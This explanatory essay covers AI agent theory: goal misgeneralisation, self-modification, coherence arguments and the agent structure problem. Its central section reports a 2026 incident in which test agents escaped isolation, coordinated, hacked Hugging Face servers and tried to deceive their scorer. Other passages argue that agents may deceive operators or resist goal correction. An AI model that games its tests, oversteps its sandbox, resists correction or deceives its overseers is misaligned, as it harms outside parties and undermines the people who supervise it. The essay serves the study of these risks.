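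The same error does more damage when more is at stake. Suppose a more capable courier could raise the chance of success for each of 1,000 deliveries by 0.25, but only by making 800 strangers worse off. It would count a gain of 250 against a loss of 240 and go ahead, although people would count the loss as 400.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also support the view that people can tolerate or correct errors. If the agent can leave every attribute missing from its goal unchanged, then with a suitable proxy goal, any improvement in the proxy score is a real improvement. They admit that this is hard, because the agent would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

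Their other remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the agent a new goal, made up of the attributes that would currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the ranking example, revenue and engagement are the right choices at the start, since the website has little of either. By the middle stage, no attribute is worth more than another at the margin, so the designers should stop the system there. Updating the goal can lead to improvement even if its list of attributes is incomplete.

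This guarantee holds only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to react, does not interfere with the corrections, and does not waste what it takes from the missing attributes. If it could destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, the safest policy would be to switch it off at once.

The last condition is harder to meet for an agent with wide reach. If the agent's model includes the people who can change its goal, preventing the change may help it achieve its present goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that such an agent could have a reason to deceive its operators. So the same error in values might be tolerable in a slow agent that people can correct, but dangerous in one that acts on a large scale and can stop them from correcting it.

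### When skills carry over and goals don't

An agent's values can also look right throughout training and go wrong afterwards. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

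Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the intended goal does not. During training, the same moves reached both the coin and the end of the level, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward.

An agent's growing reach can create new settings of this kind even if nobody moves a coin. Suppose a company trains couriers in buildings where nobody can book the lift. A courier that cares only about speed may behave exactly like one that also cares about other people. Their behaviour begins to differ once they learn that they can cancel other people's bookings. Watching them during training wouldn't show which had the better values.

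The game agent could do little harm beyond missing a coin. In July 2026, far more capable agents caused damage outside the setting their developer intended for them, and their training may have contributed.

### The Hugging Face incident

During cybersecurity tests, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

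OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a security task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, often while looking for a way to cheat, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took full control of at least one machine.

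Hugging Face's servers were outside the agents' task domain, and many of the agents recognised this in their written reasoning. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. The agents seem to have wanted information about the automated scorer that would mark their work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on the test. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it.

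OpenAI hadn't included any such check. METR concludes that the agents could have had perfect scores just by submitting the answers they had obtained by cheating. The agents attacked a real company to get around an obstacle that existed only in their world model, so these errors made them more dangerous.

The agents' reach included other agents, the scoring process and another company's computers. METR judges that together the agents achieved milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. A developer who tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what a group can do.

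The agents' values rarely restrained them, even when they had ethical doubts. One agent did recognise the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Many agents represented the limits and went past them anyway, so ignorance of the limits wasn't the only problem.

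Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

### Goal-directed agents or trained habits?

The incident looks like general-purpose search at work. The agents wanted a passing score, and they treated an outside company's servers as a possible means to it. METR used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their motives could overlap:

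| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A reader of a Planned Obsolescence essay by one of the investigators suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful for doing so. This fits the behaviour of one leading agent, which helped with the attack on the chance that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to stop pursuing this because other agents found no connection, although METR notes that it may just have run out of time.

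Alternatively, training may have given the agents habits that they followed without much planning. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Persistence and collaboration are useful in ordinary work, but they could have carried over to a setting where the only ways forward were illegitimate.

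Some of the agents' behaviour fits habit or imitation better than careful planning. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and some joined in without much thought. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason to continue. Others volunteered to help the group by running experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it had nothing to lose. Some volunteers did think their score was already beyond saving, but others said they wanted to help their peers.

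These explanations are compatible. Trained habits could explain why the agents kept going, cooperated and looked for exploits. They don't so easily explain why the agents chose Hugging Face, since that choice depended on beliefs about what its servers might contain. In choosing a target for that reason, the agents used a world model to find means to an end. Their ends seem to have been a mixture of their own scores and the group's success, and METR's account doesn't establish that all the agents shared one stable goal.

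The evidence for power-seeking is also mixed. The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials were gathering resources useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence would predict. But OpenAI was testing their ability to break into software, and gaining access is part of that skill. The same behaviour in an agent booking flights would be much stronger evidence of a general tendency to seek power.

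METR had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and had no time to check the table of motives in detail. It couldn't run the main model, and the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how training had produced the behaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that most of the activity came from a research model it used only internally, and that the models ran with reduced safeguards. We can't infer from this incident how often a publicly released model would do the same.

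## Agents that model and change themselves

So far the courier robot has changed only its model of the building, by learning. Its goal and planner are still as its designers left them. An agent that learned enough about itself could change those too. Dovetail regards this as a major reason agents are dangerous, since such an agent could give itself more power to optimise.

### From a self-model to self-modification

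Dovetail's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that happens to get the right observations learns a self-model, the part of its world model that represents the agent itself.
2. Its own design is then something it can steer, like anything else in its model.
3. It predicts that a design closer to an ideal utility maximiser would choose actions with higher expected utility, judged by its present values.
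4. Changing its design therefore has high expected utility too, so the agent has a reason to do it.

The conclusion is only that the agent has an incentive and may act on it. Dovetail notes that an agent has several parts, so an ideal agent needs an ideal version of each. An agent could move towards this ideal with a better planner, a more accurate world model or more consistent values. The case for wanting a better planner is the simplest.

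### Installing a better planner

Suppose the courier's planner is too crude to find any plan with more than a 0.7 chance of delivering the parcel by noon. A better planner, which the courier could download, would find a plan with a 0.95 chance. The installation fails with probability f, and then the courier delivers nothing. It should install the planner only if

0.95(1 − f) > 0.7

which means only if f is below about 0.26. With f = 0.1, installing gives a 0.855 chance of delivery. With f = 0.4 it gives 0.57, and the courier should keep its old planner.

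The limit can be much higher when the courier has many deliveries ahead. If the courier loses only one delivery to a failed installation before an engineer restores the old planner, then over 100 deliveries it should install whenever f is below about 0.97. If a failure disables the courier permanently, the limit stays at 0.26 however many deliveries remain.

The courier can recognise this option only if its model predicts that downloading the file would replace its planner, that the new planner would then choose its actions, and that those actions would make delivery more likely. It also needs an estimate of f. Even with a perfect map of the building, a courier with no model of its own software would see no reason to download the file.

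The figure of 0.95 is hard to obtain because the courier needs indirect evidence for it, such as the delivery records of other couriers that use the new planner. If the courier worked out the better plan itself, it could follow that plan and skip the installation.

If the courier upgrades its planner and the better plan is to cancel a stranger's lift booking, the upgrade helps the courier and harms the stranger. The courier's model may have already included the booking system, and the bookings may have been safe only because the old planner was too crude to find that plan. So an agent may be able to remove one of the limits on its own reach by improving its planner. It could also remove limits set by its model, since it can aim for "a more accurate map" without knowing what the map will show.

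### Omohundro's drives

The argument predates Dovetail's wiki. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to model and improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess-playing robot to explain how an agent might reason about changing itself. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so the improvement is very valuable to it. But a change that subtly altered its goal could make it act against its present goal for just as long. The robot therefore has reason to study itself carefully before changing anything. It also has reason to state its goal explicitly, because later versions of the robot will make further changes and need to know what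 those changes are for.

Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such a system from improving itself. If designers blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation. This assumes a very capable system. The courier's designers could probably stop it by withholding permission to install software.

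According to Omohundro, such systems will also usually protect their goals, because an agent that wants to win chess games expects to win fewer if it stops wanting to. He allowed for three exceptions:

- An agent might have a goal about its own goal. For example, it might want the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero.
- Storing the utility function might take up so much space that deleting the parts it never uses is worthwhile.
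- An agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even a costly one, and letting them see it.

Omohundro considered the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more plausible, since people also gain from being known to hold grudges.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the claim about goal preservation mathematically. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent:

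- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if it could never change.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

Suppose the courier has ten deliveries ahead, each with a 0.7 chance of success. It can also replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a utility of 1. If it did, it would no longer have any reason to move, and would stand in the lobby all day. The three kinds of courier would score the options like this:

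| Kind of courier | Score for keeping its goal | Score for replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic courier expects ten perfect scores. The ignorant one expects to keep delivering parcels whatever its utility function is, so it might disable itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents tend to be ignorant in this sense if their designers assume that actions cannot affect the agent itself, an assumption also built into AIXI.

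Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still change itself, but only in ways that don't make it worse at pursuing its original goal. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

The theorem fits Dovetail's argument less well than it first appears, because it assumes the agent already chooses optimally. Such an agent can't raise its expected utility by installing a better planner. The courier can, because its planner is poor, but for the same reason the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will choose its upgrades well. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

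Goal preservation is desirable only if the goal is good. Suppose an engineer wants to make the courier count the stranger's loss so that it stops cancelling bookings. The correction would cut the courier's chance of achieving its present goal from 0.95 to 0.7, so a realistic courier has reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore, or turn itself into an agent that no longer learns what people value. The theorem also does not rule out a chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won.

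### Errors in the self-model

An agent can't store a complete model of itself, but the courier doesn't need one to decide whether to install a planner. It only needs to know how often the planner succeeds and how often installation fails, much as people can choose glasses without understanding the retina.

Mistakes in those few figures matter more. If the courier believes that f is 0.1 when it is 0.4, it will install the planner expecting a 0.855 chance of delivery, but the actual chance will be 0.57. Dovetail's argument implies that an agent will change itself when the change is better according to its model, whether or not the change would actually help.

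Accurate self-knowledge can cause trouble too. Suppose the courier knows itself so well that it is certain it won't install the planner. A standard method for calculating the expected utility of installing the planner divides by the probability that the courier installs it, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, so it takes the $5. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. The agent never takes the $10, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption.

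Occasional random actions help in many cases, but they are a poor way to learn about self-modification, because a bad modification could leave the agent unable to act again. People manage to take the $10 without any of this, so good reasoning about oneself must be possible, but Demski and Garrabrant don't claim to know how it works.

An agent might leave a known error in its model uncorrected. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes a hypothetical agent whose designers have trained it to predict disaster whenever it deceives people or secretly modifies itself, although it has enough data to know that no disaster follows. When the agent considers correcting the prediction, it foresees that the corrected agent would go on to do forbidden things. It scores that future with the uncorrected model, so the score is terrible and it leaves the model alone. The essay doesn't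 offer this as a safety method, but the example shows that an agent with a reason to want a better planner may have no reason to want a better model.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that installs a new planner hands its future decisions to something more capable than itself. If the courier could predict every decision the new planner would make, it wouldn't need the planner. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for the ability to trust a future self to pursue one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. People do this when they plan a drive to a new city and leave the details for later.

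This kind of trust is hard to justify for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the courier and its new planner use the same rules of proof. To trust the planner in advance, the courier would want to prove that anything those rules prove is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that if the rules can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", they can also prove X. If the courier could prove that its rules are reliable about everything, it could therefore prove any statement, including a false one such as "the parcel is already on the top floor" while it is still holding the parcel in the lobby.

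An agent that trusts its successors without a reason might put off charging its battery because tomorrow's version can do it, and tomorrow's version might think the same. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They report that the known results on trust cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

One reply is that real agents don't need proof. The courier could look at 1,000 deliveries by robots with the new planner and estimate its reliability. Any remaining distrust then works like a second chance of failure. If f is 0.1 and there is a further probability g that the new planner would pursue some other goal and deliver nothing, the courier should install it only if

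0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − g) > 0.7

so only if g is below about 0.18. Distrust of this kind makes self-modification less attractive without ruling it out. The estimate of g may be poor, however. The CoinRun agent also had an excellent record until somebody moved the coin.

According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system that has copied itself will usually still want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment. Similar doubt about a successor would favour small upgrades over handing everything to a new agent. But an agent can't avoid the problem altogether by refusing upgrades, because learning also changes it. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

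### Values that change

The argument also requires the agent to have values stable enough to judge the change by. Suppose the courier cares mostly about speed on some days and mostly about politeness on others, depending on what it has just experienced. It might install a planner that cancels bookings on a speedy day and remove it on a polite one. Each change would serve its values at the time, but together they would leave the courier as it was before.

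*Contra “Strong Coherence”* disputes the assumption that intelligent systems have fixed terminal goals, and draws instead on shard theory, an account of how values form during training. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists the messiness of human motivation as one of four possible weaknesses in that framework.

We may be able to use the argument to predict that an agent like the courier will change itself, but not what it will become. A defender could say that changeable values waste effort, which gives the agent a reason to settle them. But the courier would have to choose which values to keep, and its speedy and polite selves would choose differently.

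### Whether agents gain by becoming utility maximisers

An agent may start without a utility function, but Omohundro argued that it would want one, because without one it could spend resources and gain nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they find, but an agent examining its own design could look for all of them and remove any it could fix without using too many resources.

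Researchers call this a coherence argument, and they dispute its force. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 for those twitches and 0 for anything else. So even if advanced AI systems maximise utility, it doesn't follow that they will pursue goals in any worrying sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

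Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the preferences an agent actually has matter, not the ones an observer could invent for it. In one of her examples, an assistant robot buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. If the robot really wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this outcome. Grace expects that such changes will usually make an agent pursue its goals more effectively, because it stops working against itself.

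Shah's objection barely weakens Dovetail's version, because Dovetail defines a utility maximiser by its structure. The twitching robot counts as one only if it contains an algorithm that chooses twitches for their utility.

Thornley (2023) raises a more serious objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, which examines the theorems researchers usually cite and finds none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid throwing away things it values. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating them.

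Thornley focuses on completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

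An agent with such a gap seems open to exploitation. It might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But it can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, it would refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley argues that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are consistent, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead. It would then have no need to become a utility maximiser. According to Thornley, Omohundro's derivation failed because it overlooked completeness.

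In a note, Grace similarly says it isn't clear to her that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, although she guesses that such creatures often do. She also points out that people are still incoherent in some choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure to become coherent can't be overwhelming.

These objections weaken the claim that agents will want to turn their values into a utility function. But the courier still has a reason to install a better planner, as long as it prefers a higher chance of delivery. An agent with preferential gaps could want the same upgrade. Dovetail's argument is therefore stronger for improvements to planning than for the other changes needed to become an ideal agent.

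### When developers make the improvements

Grace lists two other ways pressure towards coherence could change AI systems. Their makers may prefer coherent systems, and coherent systems may outcompete less coherent ones. Neither requires an agent to want to change itself.

Developers can also use AI to improve AI, as when an engineer asks a language model to speed up the code that trains its successor. The model could do this well by treating the code like any other program, without a self-model and without caring what the successor values. The engineer chose the goal and decides whether to use the result. Success would show that the model has some of the skills that self-improvement requires, but not that it would use them to serve its own values. Better evidence of that would be a system that improved its own planner without being asked and rejected an equally good planner with a different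 goal.

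## Measuring how much agent structure a system has

The courier can install a better planner because its designers built the planner as a separate part. Training a neural network produces millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled as planner, model or values. To find out whether a network is an agent, we have to look inside it, which is hard, or infer its structure from its behaviour. The theorems about general agents establish that a competent system has the information in a world model, but not that any part of the system searches that information for ways to reach a goal.

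### The agent structure problem

Dovetail traces the problem to a short 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant didn't accept a giant look-up table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to fill in the table might be to use an agent. He therefore proposed that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, its history, or whatever process brought it to our attention. He mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was both true and useful.

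The longer version is easier to believe, but we learn less from it about any particular system. If engineers worked out the courier's best action in every situation and stored the answers in a table, the engineers did the planning and the courier only reads the table.

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) requires the structure to be inside the system. Wentworth hopes to show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimises more strongly. He also adds a condition to his earlier definition of search, that almost no information except the goal and the plan may pass between the search and the rest of the system. The world model needs a similar boundary. It takes in observations and answers queries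 from the search, though Wentworth doesn't specify what those queries look like.

Results that only show a system behaves as if it had a model, such as the good regulator theorem, get no credit under these rules. Wentworth also lets a proof use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but requires a disproof to rule out all of them. This asymmetry is fair for a claim that nobody has stated precisely, but it means that a counterexample is likely to change the conjecture instead of refuting it.

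Flint suggested several counterexamples in the comments on Wentworth's post. A virus can make people cough all over the world without planning anything, and a simple script that exploits a software flaw can take over thousands of computers. Another reader, Adam Jermyn, replied that neither is robust. A vaccine stops the virus and a patch stops the script, whereas an agent would look for another way in. Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps producing variants that get around obstacles. Jermyn and Flint were both unsure whether natural selection has a world model and a planning process.

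### Altair's formalism

Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes what a theorem might look like if agent structure came in degrees. Altair calls anything that turns observations into actions a policy, whether or not it is an agent. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action, and the environment responds. The theorem would need:

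- a class of environments that the policies might face
- a class of policies that includes look-up tables, ideal agents and much in between
- a score for each policy's performance across all the environments up to time t
- the length of each policy's description, in bits
- a degree of agent structure, struct(π), which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a look-up table

Imagine running every policy in every environment, then keeping only those that are at most n bits long and fall short of ideal performance by at most δ. Altair wants a function ε such that every remaining policy π satisfies

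struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Suppose a system is a billion bits long, has run for 10,000 steps, and has performed within 1% of the ideal. If the function gave 0.3 for those figures, we would know without inspecting the system's internals that its agent structure was at least 0.7.

Altair hopes for a function that shrinks towards 0 as the policies run for longer and come closer to the ideal, since a function that always equals 1 would satisfy the inequality but be uninformative. The post writes this limit with δ going to infinity, which looks like a mistake because δ is a shortfall. The limit on program length must also be high enough to include at least one ideal agent, because a very short program may be unable to perform well.

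Altair says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its objects have a type but no definition. He hasn't settled on a class of environments or a performance score, although expected utility is the most natural choice for the latter. The largest gap is the missing definition of struct. One courier might have an excellent map but look only one step ahead, while another might plan whole journeys on a crude map. The proposal doesn't determine which courier has more agent structure, and a score of 0.7 has no meaning until someone defines the scale.

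Altair also lists other possible answers. Any policy that does better than average may have some agent structure, or agent structure may be undecidable, meaning that no program could detect it correctly in every case.

### A rule for mazes and a table for everything

The class of environments has to be varied, because a simple rule can succeed in a simple class. Altair's example is the rule "stay against the left wall". In a maze without loops, someone who follows it eventually walks down every corridor and finds the exit. The rule works in infinitely many mazes without a map or predictions. It is also very short, so a length limit wouldn't exclude it, but a wider class that included mazes with loops would. In a maze with loops, the exit might be in the middle, next to a section of wall that doesn't connect to the rest, and the walker could circle forever without reaching it.

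A look-up table has the opposite problem. It can copy any agent in any class of environments for a limited time, but it is enormous. Alex's Notes, a set of online notes on an AI textbook, gives its size. If each step brings one of |P| possible observations and the table has to last for T steps, it needs one row for every possible history:

rows = |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ

Even with only two possible observations at each step, the number of rows roughly doubles with every extra step.

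| Steps | Rows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

A program that works out its actions can run for more steps without getting longer. Suppose the length limit is 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and each row takes one bit, enough to choose between two actions. The table then fits within the limit for at most 21 steps. For chess, the table would have 10¹⁵⁰ entries according to the notes, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

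If the rows follow a pattern, a shorter program may be able to reproduce the whole table. Altair answers that this program is a different policy, and that the pattern it uses is its structure.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) develops this into a test for a program whose length we know but whose workings we can't see. A table has to store every input on which it gives the right answer, along with the output. If m inputs and their m outputs are all different, then even the most efficient code needs at least

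2m × log₂(2m) bits

For example, a table that answers 502 such inputs correctly would need about 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that does so isn't a table. The program may still be computing a different function from the one the tester has in mind, if both give the same answers on those inputs.

This test is less useful for agents. A program could calculate a row number from the input and store only the outputs. One reader raised a similar possibility, and the post's author agreed that ruling out tables anywhere in a program depends on the number of different outputs. A courier with ten possible actions has only ten different outputs, however many situations we test.

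Programs that mix calculation with lookup tables are hard to place on any scale of agent structure. The post describes a program that squares the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a small table. The program works for any whole number, even though part of it is a table. Similarly, a courier might plan its route by search but look up which button to press in the lift. A definition of struct would have to specify how much each part counts.

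### A theorem about finite policies

Altair suggested another way to exclude tables: enlarge the class of environments until the table runs out of rows. Dovetail's fellowship programme has since produced a small theorem based on this idea. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a February 2026 talk on it by Winter Cross, a research fellow.

The theorem concerns policies that are finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it to a new state or leaves it where it is. Here the input is the goal and the history so far, and the policy takes the action assigned to the state the machine ends in.

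The environments form a growing sequence, each containing the one before. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over every starting state and goal, and its robustness is how fast that sum increases as the environment grows.

Suppose an office building keeps expanding, and the route from any office to the lift includes at least one left turn and one right turn. A courier that only turns left never reaches the lift. A courier that has a table of directions for 100 offices and turns left everywhere else reaches the lift from those 100 offices, whether the building has 1,000 offices or 10,000. If every corner has a correct sign, a courier that follows the signs reaches the lift from every office.

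The proof generalises this comparison:

1. A table covers a finite number of starting states and goals. For all others, the policy takes the same default action every time.
2. As the environment grows, the table's performance therefore can't exceed that of a policy that always takes the default action by more than a fixed amount.
3. A policy more robust than every such one-action policy is therefore not a table. At least two of its actions must each be its response to infinitely many inputs.
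4. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by returning to states it has already visited. So for each of those two actions, it has a loop that it can go round any number of times before taking the action.

The proof counts these as two loops, although they can run through the same states. For example, a machine that switches between two states with every symbol has one loop for both actions.

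The loops show that the policy exploits some pattern that many inputs share. Solving the agent structure problem requires this kind of inference from behaviour to structure, but here it reveals very little structure. The courier that follows signs needs only two states, one for "the last sign pointed left" and one for "the last sign pointed right". It has the required loops, but it doesn't predict anything, represent values or search. According to the theorem's write-up, loops are a long way from agency. Possible next steps in the write-up are to extend the result to more powerful kinds of machine, or to find assumptions about the environment that would force a robust policy to contain something like a world model or a search.

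### Whether training favours search

Without a theorem that connects behaviour to search, researchers have argued about which programs training is likely to find. Wentworth expects training to favour general-purpose search because it favours compact programs. A program that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it.

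Suppose a network has 100 switches. A program that needs 20 of them in particular positions leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement it. A program that needs 30 leaves 70 free, so 2⁷⁰ settings implement it. A random setting is 1,024 times as likely to implement the first program as the second.

If training also presents many different problems, the network needs to be general as well as compact. A single search process that accepts any goal, and calls itself to solve subproblems, could replace many specialised routines. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, added that the world also favours general problem-solving, because agents often face situations they couldn't have memorised, and where failure is fatal, only those that can solve new problems survive.

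Ivan Vendrov had recently argued the opposite. The shortest program for a task is often very inefficient to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. For ten items this takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, perhaps 50 sequential steps, and any computation it uses to compare options can't be used to improve a direct response. Vendrov thought gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training, might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead.

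Vendrov also doubted that gradient descent selects for short programs. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, he pointed out that a standard training technique penalises large parameter values rather than long descriptions. He added that if training left most parameters free, engineers should be able to shrink a model like *GPT-3* by a factor of 10 to 100, but at the time they managed only about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that leaving even half the parameters free would be a strong preference for compactness. The freedom might also be spread across combinations of parameters, in which case engineers couldn't remove individual ones.

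Vendrov uses "search" to mean comparing several candidates, while Wentworth defines it more broadly. Vendrov accepted that general methods for making heuristics were a strong reason to expect searches like A* inside networks, and said the essay had moved him substantially toward that view. He remained unconvinced by the compactness argument.

His point about limited computation applies most clearly to a single pass through a network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for each token (a word or part of a word), so it can use thousands of passes to make one decision. In the discussion of *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), the post's author and some readers disagree about how much this helps. The author suspects that a search would have to carry its progress from pass to pass in single tokens of about ten bits each. The readers reply that later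 passes can also use the network's internal states from earlier ones.

Another reader suggests why gradient descent might favour special-purpose routines even though evolution produced people. Evolution keeps random changes that help over a whole lifetime, so a very general ability gains an advantage each time it proves useful. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve performance on particular training examples, and may never make a change that helps only across many of them. The reader calls this theory unpolished, and others in the discussion point out that natural selection has mostly produced rather narrow intelligences.

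### Planning and modelling mixed together

Even if a trained system does plan, it may not have the separate parts that Wentworth's version requires. Flint proposed a way to construct such a system in the comments on Wentworth's post. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample several possible world models.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that score higher.

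Suppose the courier has to decide how many minutes to allow for the lift. One model predicts 2 minutes and another predicts 6, and the evidence gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In each round, the courier moves its plan a small fraction of the way towards 2 and a third of that fraction of the way towards 6. It then discards both models and keeps only the new plan. The plan settles at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 minutes. A conventional agent that stored the two probabilities and then minimised the expected squared error would also allow 3 minutes.

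The courier never stores its overall beliefs about the lift in its memory. But it still models the world, because it scores possible models in every round, as one reader of Flint's comment noticed. The example therefore counts against the need for a separate, stored world model, but not against the need for modelling.

Flint concedes that the mixed version generally needs more computation, and thinks it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. Another of his examples suggests how the pursuit of efficiency could lead to this separation. A computer deploys simple robots each day, keeps the best and makes more like them. The system improves slowly, and its world model is hard to locate. To speed it up, engineers train a predictor on video from the robots and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The system now has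 an obvious world model and search process. However, Flint suspects that this is only one way to organise information for action.

The mixed courier also shows a gap in Altair's formalism. Its program may be about as short as the conventional courier's, so a length limit wouldn't exclude it. Either struct has to count mixed planning as agent structure, or the formalism also needs a limit on computing time. The first option seems better for judging danger, because a low score for the mixed courier would be misleading. If one of the sampled models included the booking system, the mixed courier could find the plan to cancel a stranger's booking, just as the conventional courier does.

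### What each answer would mean

If the conjecture is true in something like Altair's form, testers could calculate a minimum degree of agent structure from a system's size, running time and performance. Dovetail notes that developers already train their systems to a measured level of performance, so that figure might already be available. The system could have more agent structure than the minimum, because it could contain a planner that had no effect during the test. The calculation also wouldn't show what the system values. But developers who trained a system to do well across many environments would have to expect it to be an agent, even if they had wanted only a tool.

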